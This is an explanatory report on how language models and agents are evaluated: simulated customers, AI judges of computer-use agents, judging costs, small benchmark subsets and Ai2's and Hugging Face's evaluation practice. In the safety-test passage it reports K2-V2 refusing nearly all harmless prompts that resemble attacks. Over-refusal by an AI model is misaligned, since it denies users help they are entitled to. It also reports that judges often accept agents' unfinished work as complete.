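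The mock phone also limits the mistakes the simulated customer can make. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 16% for the telecom customer, including 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% for the retail customer. The tasks differ in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Other designs have the simulator check its draft messages or keep a record of which goals remain. *ARGUS* (2026) uses both kinds as baselines for its own simulator, which follows an agenda.

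Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, released τ³-bench in March 2026. It adds voice conversations and tasks that require searching company documents, and corrects faults in the older tasks.

Scoring by database needs no judge, but a model still has to play the customer, and that model is often commercial. *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6. An open-weight model can play the customer instead, though this may affect the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with the open-weight Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores from different simulated customers are therefore not comparable.

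### Simulated users compared with people

Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, based on five runs with a simulated customer. The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

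These averages are close only because larger errors partly canceled out. Across the six levels, the two success rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. Part of the first gap may be chance, since an agent can fail a task five times and still succeed on the sixth.

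The agent's success rate also varied between groups of users. It was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. A developer who tests with one simulated customer would not see such differences.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, then had 31 models play the same role, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models were easier to serve than people, giving names and order numbers before the agent asked and rarely complaining. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were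 short, compared with 29% of people's.

The researchers combined such differences into an index from 0 to 100. For each behavior, they compare how often the model (M) and people (H) show it:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. The index averages the scores for four groups of behaviors with two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings of the agent match those from people. One group of people compared with another scores 92.7. The best simulator, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5. A developer loses little realism by using an open-weight model as the customer, but no model tested scores close to people.

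An easy simulated customer is less of a problem for comparing agents if it helps them all equally. Both studies gave people only one agent to talk to, so they don't show whether simulated customers would rank several agents in the wrong order.

### Open models trained to play the user

Chat models may make poor simulated users because their developers trained them to be helpful assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model, UserLM-8b, from the base version of Llama 3 8B, using the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarized what each user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM-8b learned to write each user message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to output an end marker where the real user had stopped.

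UserLM-8b predicted the end of conversations with an F1 of 63.5%, while GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user, scored 1.4% because it hardly ever ended a conversation. In another test, where the assistant said it didn't know the answer and asked the user for it, UserLM-8b stayed in the user role 94% of the time and GPT-4o did so 39% of the time.

Naous and colleagues then simulated conversations about 65 math and coding tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no people did these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also gave the assistant only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a name for the function. The simulated user may therefore have caused some of the assistant's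 failures.

On τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, lower than Qwen2.5-7B. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with each of the study's four specialized simulators than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. Training on loosely stated goals may not prepare a model to play a customer with exact details and conditions.

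Better prompts don't easily fix the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a 50-task trial. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### What a check of the end state misses

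The participants in that study also judged whether the agent had succeeded. They counted 70.6% of the attempts the program marked as failures as successes, and 33% of those it marked as passes as failures or only partial successes. Either verdict can be wrong. A customer may not notice that an agent has changed the wrong item. The program accepts only one end state, even if the customer would have been happy with another, and later audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. When company policy forbids a request, the correct result is an unchanged database, which an agent that did nothing would also leave.

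Having the simulated customer rate the agent doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale, and judged task completion slightly more strictly.

Program checks catch side effects well, since any extra change to the database makes the comparison fail. AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, has separate tests for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). But someone has to write a check for every task, and the program needs access to the final state. A developer who has only saved records of an agent's actions needs a judge that can read them.

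### OSReward's test of judges

Computer-use agents operate a browser, desktop or phone by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges can tell from the record whether such an agent completed its task. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted about 800 instructions that people had checked. Three annotators independently read every screenshot, thought and action in each of 1,128 records. All three agreed on 75% of the records, and two senior reviewers settled the rest together or discarded faulty records. A guessed answer counted as a failure even if it was correct. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures, and took about 800 hours of human work.

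The researchers also selected 284 especially hard records, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. About 70% of these are failures, many of which look like completed tasks.

The researchers tested 27 judges, 17 commercial and 10 open-weight. Each judge received the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions but only the last five screenshots. The table gives some of the results in percent. The last row shows OS-Shepherd, a judge they trained themselves.

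| Judge | Weights | Accuracy, all | Failures caught, all | Accuracy, hard | Failures caught, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Commercial | 89.7 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Commercial | 89.5 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open | 85.9 | 79.2 | 54.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Open | 85.8 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open | 76.7 | 59.9 | 39.4 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Open | 74.0 | 54.9 | 31.4 | 2.5 |
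| OS-Shepherd 9B | Open | 86.1 | 86.0 | 60.2 | 57.6 |

The largest open-weight judges come within four points of the best commercial one on the full set, but they miss more than half of the hard failures. The best accuracy on the hard set is no higher than a judge could get by marking every record as a failure. That judge would recognize no successes, though, while Claude Opus 4.8 recognizes about 70% of both successes and failures.

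### False reports of success

In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. This bias can change a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents each complete half of their tasks, but the second agent's failures look like those in the hard set. At the rates in the table, Qwen3.5 397B would give the first agent about 58% and the second about 76% if it accepted 95% of both agents' successes.

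The judges rely mostly on the agent's own account. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Showing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point and altered 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge at a higher temperature. Judges also had more trouble with failures visible only on the screen than with bad plans, which show up in the text.

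Judges do worse on long records. On OSWorld, an older desktop benchmark that uses programs to check results, eight judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% when records were longer than 16 steps, and the share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Judges often can't confirm work that an agent did much earlier from the last few screenshots, but showing them up to 16 screenshots didn't consistently help in the OSReward tests.

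Combining judges hardly helps, as in Kohli's panel. Judges from different model families agreed almost as much as judges from the same family (average Cohen's kappa of 0.709 and 0.731), and a majority vote of the top three was about one point better than the best single judge. More reasoning helped weak judges most, adding 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly telling the judge to check that the task was completed, but have not tested this.

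Training helped much more. To make OS-Shepherd, the researchers had several strong judges label a large collection of other records and kept those on which nearly all the judges agreed. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on about 97,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 records, mostly false successes. Accuracy on the full set rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, matching the average of the 17 commercial judges. On the hard set, the model caught 57.6% of failures, up from 14.1%, but accepted only 66.3% of successes, down from 97.7%. A 35-billion-parameter version was hardly better.

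OS-Shepherd runs without a commercial model, but it learned to imitate reasoning that came, where possible, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who repeats the method therefore faces the same questions about terms of service as with other judges trained on commercial models' verdicts.

Judges are even weaker at grading how well an agent completed a task. GPT-5.5 scored 58.7% when judging whether successful agents had stayed within the request, while giving every record the same grade would score 50%. A program that tests for unintended changes is safer where one exists.

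### Judges that run their own checks

Sometimes the record doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs. In one OSReward case, an agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero when the correct result from the source data was not zero. A judge that can open the file could recalculate the result instead of trusting the agent's report.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that gather evidence before giving a verdict. The judge chooses a check, such as reading a file, querying a database, running code or looking up a source. It adds the result to its notes, then either chooses another check or gives a verdict. Developers can also fix the sequence of checks in advance. Simply asking several models for a score and taking a vote doesn't count as this kind of judging, because it adds no new evidence.

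The survey compares five such judges on three benchmarks and finds uneven gains. Those benchmarks mainly test preferences between answers, so they are a poor measure of how reliably a judge finds missing evidence in an agent's files or database. The method also requires the files, database or website as the agent left them. Developers using it should save that state at the end of each run and let the judge work on a copy, so its checks can't alter the result.

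## What each method costs

In 2023, paying crowdworkers to compare 1,000 pairs of answers cost about $300. In 2026, the cheapest open-weight judge in JudgeArena's tests could compare the same number for $0.25. Program checks and scoring by probability need no judge, so the only cost is running the model under test.

### Prices per thousand comparisons

Dubois and colleagues paid AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers $0.25 per comparison. The total was $300 per 1,000 comparisons rather than $250, probably because the hiring platform charged a fee. At that rate, evaluating one model on 805 prompts cost $242. The simulated raters cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons.

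A 2024 version of the *AlpacaEval* software page gives prices for several judges on similar data. GPT-4 cost $13.60 per 1,000 comparisons and took 24 minutes. The open-weight Llama 3 70B cost $0.40, took under four minutes and agreed with raters almost as often as GPT-4 did. Crowdworkers needed about ten hours of work.

According to the AlpacaEval software page, a full run with the default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, costs less than $10. Salinas and colleagues use an estimate of about $24 per run from the 2024 paper on MixEval. Long answers cost more to judge than short ones, so both figures may be right for different models.

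The 2026 prices in the table come from Lushtaku and colleagues, who used the rates of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The last column assumes 805 prompts and one verdict per prompt.

| Method | Year | Per 1,000 comparisons | Per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 2023 | $300 | $242 |
| AlpacaFarm's simulated raters | 2023 | $12 | $9.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, higher estimate | 2024 | about $30 | $24 |
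| Llama 3 70B (open) | 2024 | $0.40 | $0.32 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (open) | 2026 | $4.16 | $3.35 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (open) | 2026 | $4.07 | $3.28 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B (open, trained to judge) | 2026 | $0.74 | $0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash (commercial) | 2026 | $0.47 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (commercial) | 2026 | $0.36 | $0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 2026 | $0.25 | $0.20 |

The studies used different answers and judge prompts, so small cost differences between years mean little. In the 2026 rows, an open-weight judge isn't always cheaper than a commercial one. Qwen3.5 27B costs 16 times as much as the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B, perhaps because it writes more before its verdict or because its hosts charge more per token. The judge's prompt also affects the cost. Gemini 3.1 Flash costs $0.47 with JudgeArena's short prompt and $1.14 with Arena-Hard's, which tells the judge to answer the question itself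 first.

### Why AlpacaFarm's savings appear as 25, 45 and 50 times

The AlpacaFarm paper variously describes its simulated raters as 25, 45 and 50 times cheaper than human raters. The 25-fold figure is for testing models, where 1,000 comparisons cost $12 with simulated raters and $300 with human ones.

The last is for training, where a program flips 25% of the verdicts at random. Tossing a coin for half of the comparisons has the same effect, because half of the tosses will match the verdict the model would have given. The model then has to judge only the other half of the comparisons, so the price falls to $6 per 1,000.

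The figure of 45 appears, without a calculation, in the paper's introduction and in the May 2023 announcement by Dubois and colleagues. It implies a price of $6.67 per 1,000, so it may be an earlier estimate of the training cost. The right figure for evaluation is 25.

The announcement also puts the price of a whole simulated experiment at just under $200. Training feedback and one evaluation cost $70, training the starting model and the reward model cost $63, and two hours of reinforcement learning cost another $63. The feedback alone would have cost $3,000 with human raters.

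### A budget for 20 checkpoints

Suppose a developer wants to compare 20 checkpoints with a reference model on 805 prompts each, which makes 16,100 comparisons.

| Method | Verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one per comparison (2023) | 16,100 | $4,840 |
| GPT-4 Turbo at $24 per model (2024) | 16,100 | $480 |
| AlpacaFarm's simulated raters (2023) | 16,100 | $193 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, both orders (2026) | 32,200 | $134 |
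| Gemma 4 31B, both orders (2026) | 32,200 | $8 |

Having three people judge each pair would raise the first figure to about $14,500. When the verdicts cost $8, the developer can easily afford to have each pair judged in both orders, add more prompts or use a second judge.

### What the prices leave out

A judge's bill depends on how much it reads and writes. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, lists the quantities a developer needs to estimate it:

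cost = prompts × calls per prompt × retry factor × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Reasoning can multiply the cost of a judge model's verdicts because providers charge for reasoning tokens as output. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.66 and $1.98 in off-peak hours. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) gives 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens as typical for one verdict. At those lengths, 1,000 verdicts would cost about $10.80 with Gemini and $2.80 with DeepSeek. If each judge also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict, the costs would rise to about $35 and $6.70. In tests of a cheaper Gemini judge, output including reasoning made up 60% of the bill.

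The model under test also has to write the answers, which often costs more than judging them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, assumes that a judge adds 60% to an evaluation's tokens, so answers would account for five-eighths of the total. Their share of the cost is higher when the judge is cheap and the model reasons at length. In JudgeArena's case study, reasoning models could use up to 32,768 tokens of thinking per answer. The program deleted this text before judging, but the developer still pays for generating it.

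*Beyond Questions* (2026) spent about $650 on hosted models, mainly to test 20 of them, and ran its open-weight judge on the researchers' own hardware. Evaluating agents is more expensive. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that one run of the desktop benchmark OSWorld can cost thousands of dollars per model, and suggests that this is why the benchmark's creators ran each model only once.

A developer who runs the judge on their own machines pays for hardware instead of tokens. Salinas and colleagues measured an average of 0.6 seconds per verdict on an H100 graphics processor, which they could rent for $2.79 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 verdicts cost about $0.47 if the processor is always busy. The 32,200 verdicts in the budget would take 5.4 hours and cost $15, but a developer who rented the processor for a whole day would pay $67. A team that already owns processors pays nothing extra, but has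 to take them away from training.

Checking the judge against people can cost far more than running it. At AlpacaFarm's rates, a calibration set of 200 labels costs $60, and expert raters would charge more. A separate set for each of the 20 checkpoints would cost $1,200 at those rates, or 150 times as much as the Gemma judge's verdicts.

Someone also has to set up the software, read a sample of the outputs and investigate odd results. *Evaluations*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, says evaluation used to be cheap because developers ran it on the processors they trained on. It lists engineering complexity among the reasons only large companies now find it cheap. Even an hour of an engineer's time would cost more than the verdicts in the $8 budget.

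### The cost of finding a good judge

Salinas and colleagues searched through 4,480 judges in 775 hours on an H100, at 0.6 seconds per verdict, which cost roughly $2,100. Under the older procedure, each judge would rank 20 models on AlpacaEval at $24 per model, for a total of about $2.15 million.

Most of this thousandfold saving comes from cheaper verdicts. Using open-weight judges on rented hardware instead of paying GPT-4's prices cuts the cost by a factor of 64. The rest comes from needing fewer verdicts, since the older procedure uses 72 million, about 15 times as many as the search. If the older procedure also used open-weight judges at 0.6 seconds per verdict, it would cost about $34,000.

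Few developers need such a wide search. Testing ten promising judges on the same 3,548 published votes would cost about $17 at that rate.

### Item response theory and small subsets

Using fewer questions saves money on generating answers as well as on scoring them. Many questions in a benchmark add little information, since nearly every model gets them right or nearly every model gets them wrong. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how informative each question is. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use at Ai2, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

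P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A program estimates a and b from many earlier models' results. It can then estimate a new model's ability from a few answers, giving more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones.

Some methods choose one small subset of questions for all models. tinyBenchmarks groups questions with similar item response estimates and takes the question nearest the center of each group. Anchor Points groups questions on which earlier models' confidence rises and falls together. Both need results from earlier models, which a new benchmark doesn't have. *Scales++* (2025) instead chooses questions by the mental skills they require. With 0.25% of the questions on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, it predicted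 full scores with an average error of 3.2%. That is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but the difference between two versions of one model is often smaller than this error.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts scores from as few as one to eight questions per task. It uses saved answers from earlier models, even if those models answered different questions.

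### Adaptive selection with Fluid Benchmarking

A subset that suits a weak model may be too easy for a strong one. Fluid Benchmarking therefore chooses each question according to the model's previous answers. It measures how much a question would reveal about a model by its Fisher information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question gives the most information about a model when the model has an even chance of success. For a question with a discrimination of 2, the information is 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If an equally discriminating question is 2 units harder, the same model's chance of success falls to 0.018 and the information to 0.07. About 14 of these harder questions would give as much information as the first one.

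The program gives the model the most informative question, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and repeats until it reaches a set number of questions or the estimate is precise enough. In one training run, reaching that precision took about 20 questions for early checkpoints and more than 80 for some later ones.

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the question parameters from 102 models' results on six benchmarks, then tested the method on checkpoints of six other models. The table compares the method with plain accuracy on randomly chosen questions, using two measures for which lower is better. Rank error is how far a model's predicted rank is from its rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score jumps between checkpoints.

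| Questions | Rank error, random | Rank error, Fluid | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions did better than 500 random ones on both measures. On MMLU, the reported results were better with a fiftieth of the questions. Fluid Benchmarking also avoids faulty questions, which tend to distinguish poorly between strong and weak models. A set of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking.

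The question parameters go out of date as models improve. If none of the earlier models could answer a question, the program can't estimate how hard it is, so a much stronger new model will soon be given questions that all have the same estimated difficulty. The tests covered only the first stage of training, before a model learns to hold a conversation. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) has since applied the same procedure to safety tests.

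### How small subsets confuse similar models

A benchmark subset can reproduce the overall ranking of a hundred varied models and still misorder the two that a developer cares about. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which a subset puts two models in the right order at least 80% of the time. It used published results from several hundred models to test Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks, two other selection methods and random sampling, but not adaptive selection.

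With ten questions, no method could reliably order models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. For models two points apart, the best methods ordered them correctly at most 65% of the time. With 500 questions, even random sampling ordered such pairs correctly more than 90% of the time. The advantage of choosing questions carefully had mostly disappeared by 250 questions.

Models of the same size are especially hard to separate because their scores are often close. Among instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 25 questions from MMLU-Pro were too few to order 51% of pairs reliably. A developer can use a very small subset to notice that a training run has gone wrong, but should use several hundred questions to choose between two good checkpoints.

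These studies all used questions with right and wrong answers, so their savings may not carry over to open-ended prompts scored by a judge. Cutting AlpacaEval from 805 prompts to a random 100 would save $212 per model if crowdworkers judge the answers but only 18 cents if Gemma 4 31B does, not counting the cost of generating the answers. It would also raise the standard error of a 50% win rate from 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

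## How open-weight developers evaluate their models

Two developers of fully open models, Ai2 and Hugging Face, have published detailed accounts of how they test models during development. Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and builds some of its own, including the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The table shows the number of tests at each stage and how many of them use a judge to compare answers.

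| Model | Stage | Tests | Judged comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Trial runs, 1 billion parameters | 7 | 0 |
| SmolLM3 | Trial runs, 3 billion parameters | up to 10 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 | Base model | 11 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 | Chat model | 12 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 | Base model | 43 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 | Chat model | 19 | 1 |

AlpacaEval 2 is the one model-judged test in both of Ai2's chat suites. Programs score 15 of the other 18 tests for Olmo 3's chat models, using answer keys, unit tests or checks of stated constraints. The remaining three measure accuracy when the model uses tools such as web search.

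### Trial runs before and during pretraining

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes more than 100 trial runs for SmolLM3, each meant to change only one thing. A typical trial trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight H100 processors. The team scored multiple-choice tests with cloze prompts, dividing the log probability of each answer by the answer's length in characters. For the main run, they switched to answer letters.

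To save time, the team used only 1,000 questions from each of these tests. At 50% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so a two-point difference on one test could easily be due to chance. They also dropped SIQA, a test of social reasoning, because its scores were too noisy.

The team did not rely on training loss alone, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Wikipedia is easier to predict than web pages, so a model trained on it has a lower loss but isn't necessarily more capable.

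Trials and debugging took 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. At $2 an hour, the price Ai2 assumes in its own accounts, the trials and debugging would cost about $320,000 and the main run about $550,000.

Ai2 used bits per byte on correct answers to choose the mixture of training data for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues describe how the team trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture. For each test, the team fitted a regression that predicts bits per byte from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average across the tests, while limiting how often it could repeat scarce data.

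Ai2 also grouped its tests so that no single test would determine what went into the data. The team collected 23,000 scores from 70 open-weight models, used a program to group tests that ranked the models similarly, and adjusted the groups by hand. A change meant to improve coding then had to raise the average score of the coding group.

Unlike Hugging Face, Ai2 moved from 1,000-question samples to full tests where it could. It dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favoring "yes" and "no". It also added a measure of how well a base model predicts the harder tokens in saved chatbot conversations, which gives some indication of chat ability before the model can hold a conversation.

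In March, Ai2 (2026) compared Olmo Hybrid, a newer design, with Olmo 3 before any chat training and found that Olmo Hybrid did better in every main area tested.

### Tests held out from development

A developer who uses the same tests hundreds of times tends to make choices that suit those tests. For the OLMo 2 base models, Ai2 therefore set aside four tests: AGIEval, MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and most of GSM8K. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* urges other developers to do the same and to report which tests they monitored.

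Most of OLMo 2's improvement appears to be real. OLMo 2 7B averaged 67.1 on the six development tests in the main comparison, 8 points higher than the previous 7-billion-parameter OLMo, which averaged 59.1. On the three tests that Ai2 had held out completely, the average rose by 11.5 points.

OLMo 2 7B scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on five of the six development tests but lower on all three fully held-out tests. OLMo 2 was 11 points ahead on GSM8K, but Ai2 had used 200 of that test's questions to choose training data after noticing that its models were weak at math. Ai2 also trained the model on GSM8K's separate set of training questions. These results don't prove that Ai2 overfitted to its development tests, since Llama may be better at the skills the held-out tests measure, but a reader who saw only the development scores would have wrongly expected OLMo 2 to do better on the held-out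 tests too.

Held-out tests are useful for chat models too. OLMo 2 13B scored 82.6 on IFEval and the 7B version scored 72.3, but both scored 18.7 on a version of IFEval that Ai2 had kept out of development.

For the Olmo 3 base models, Ai2 held out MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Math, BigBench-Hard and the coding test LBPP. On HumanEval, which Ai2 had monitored, Olmo 3 32B scored 65.8 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 65.6. On LBPP, Olmo scored 21.8 and Qwen scored 40.3. Qwen was also well ahead on several of the monitored coding tests, so the close HumanEval result may be the exception, rather than the gap on LBPP.

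A test is held out for a model only if the developers didn't use it to make decisions about that model. Ai2 used BigBench-Hard to compare training recipes for Olmo 3's chat models, so BigBench-Hard is held out only for the base models.

Ai2 also searched its post-training data for test questions. A program removed any training example that contained at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. It ignored common phrases and strings of math symbols to avoid false matches, but it could still miss reworded questions.

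### Shared settings for chat models

Ai2 tested Olmo 3's chat models and their rivals under the same settings: a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 32,768 tokens and no solved examples in the prompt. A program deleted any reasoning before scoring. For question-answering tests such as MMLU, Ai2 wrote one set of rules for extracting final answers, which models state in many ways. In the earlier OLMo 2 evaluation, Ai2 could not score the reasoning model QwQ 32B on two tests because the model sometimes gave its answer inside its reasoning, which caused problems with extraction.

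Shared settings are simpler and remove one source of unfairness, but no single setting suits every model. Ettinger and colleagues note that K2-V2, another fully open model, was designed for up to 128,000 tokens and would probably do better with a higher token limit. Low temperatures caused the Olmo 3 reasoning models' output to degenerate, so Ai2 could not keep the settings it had used for OLMo 2.

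The team ran every test three times on 14 models to measure how much scores vary by chance. The average standard deviation was 1.5 points on the science test GPQA, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 0.2 on PopQA, a trivia test. The difference between two models' scores from single AlpacaEval runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Averaging three runs of each model, as Ai2 did for its 7-billion-parameter comparisons, reduces this to about 1. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from using only 805 prompts.

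Exams with few questions need many more repetitions. The math exam AIME has 30 questions, so Ai2 had each model answer every question 32 times. While Ai2 was developing its recipe on 7-billion-parameter models, evaluation took 10–20% of the computing budget.

### Errors in testing rivals' models

Developers usually run rivals' models themselves, and a badly chosen prompt or rule for extracting answers can lower a rival's score. In the OLMo 2 results, Qwen3 32B scored 34.0 on GSM8K, while the smaller Qwen3 14B scored 87.3. In the Olmo 3 results, IBM's Granite 3.3 8B scored 0.0 on HumanEval but 48.5 on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Such gaps are more likely to come from the test setup than from the models.

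Hugging Face recommends that developers first check that their tests reproduce the published scores of the models they want to compare. Ai2 ran this check on Essential AI's Rnj-1 and got 16.1 on the 2025 AIME exam, while Essential AI had reported 43.3. The model tended to write code even when the task didn't call for it, and Ai2's setup did not run code for those tasks. Ai2 left Rnj-1 out of its tables.

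An average can mislead even when every score in it is correct. For six safety tests, Ai2 used WildGuard, a model trained to recognize harmful answers and refusals. K2-V2 had the highest average of the large reasoning models, at 88.5. But it answered only 5.7% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, while the other models in the table answered at least 92%. Most of the average comes from tests that reward refusing, so a model can score well by refusing too much.

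### Why Ai2 kept AlpacaEval

In the appendix on Olmo 3's tests, Ettinger and colleagues say AlpacaEval is useful because many readers like some formatting and flair, there are few other tests of general chat, and a high score brings a small laboratory attention. But they note that models that score well often overdo the formatting and flair, and they admit to being "incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it."

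When Ai2 released Olmo 3, Nathan Lambert, one of the model's developers, argued in the Interconnects newsletter that fully open models have to compete on performance and can't just reproduce what other models did six to twelve months earlier.

AlpacaEval also influenced the choice of training data. In one experiment, Ai2 added conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot, to a basic training set. The AlpacaEval score rose from 5.8 to 19.2, while the average of the seven other tests rose only from 32.3 to 32.6. Those seven tests alone would have given little reason to include WildChat, which supplied about 302,000 of the 2.15 million prompts in the Instruct model's fine-tuning data.

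Ai2 released the version of its 32-billion-parameter Instruct model from the last stage of training, even though the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8 during that stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 35.2 to 67.8. A ten-point drop on one of 16 tests lowers the average by only 0.6 points, so gains on other tests can easily hide a decline in chat performance.

### GPT-4.1 as the judge

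AlpacaEval originally used GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. Ai2 replaced it with GPT-4.1, another commercial model from OpenAI, to make the test more reliable and cut the judging cost by about 90%. Earlier estimates put that cost at $10 to $24 per model, so the new cost would be about $1 to $2.40. With a commercial judge, a developer also doesn't have to run another large model on its own processors.

Ai2 also kept AlpacaEval partly because readers can compare scores with a familiar standard, but changing the judge weakens that reason. The table shows the scores of six models in Ai2's two reports. The sampling settings also changed, so the judge may not account for all the differences.

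| Model | OLMo 2 report | Olmo 3 report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.4 | 65.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.1 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7 | 23.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.1 | 18.3 |

Five of the six models keep their order, but some scores fall by about ten points. Qwen2.5 32B moves from fourth place to first. Its new score is identical to its IFEval score in the same table, so it may be a copying error. AlpacaEval scores from the two reports are not safely comparable.

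The strongest objection to using GPT-4.1 as the judge is the risk of preference leakage, since it also wrote some of the answers Olmo 3 Instruct learned from. Ai2 publishes its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, but it can't publish GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't repeat this test if OpenAI withdraws the model. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's terms allow a competing developer to use the model this way.

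Evaluations that use commercial judges can also fail for technical reasons. When Ai2 ran AlpacaEval on K2-V2, its software could not parse the judge's output, so K2-V2 has no AlpacaEval score.

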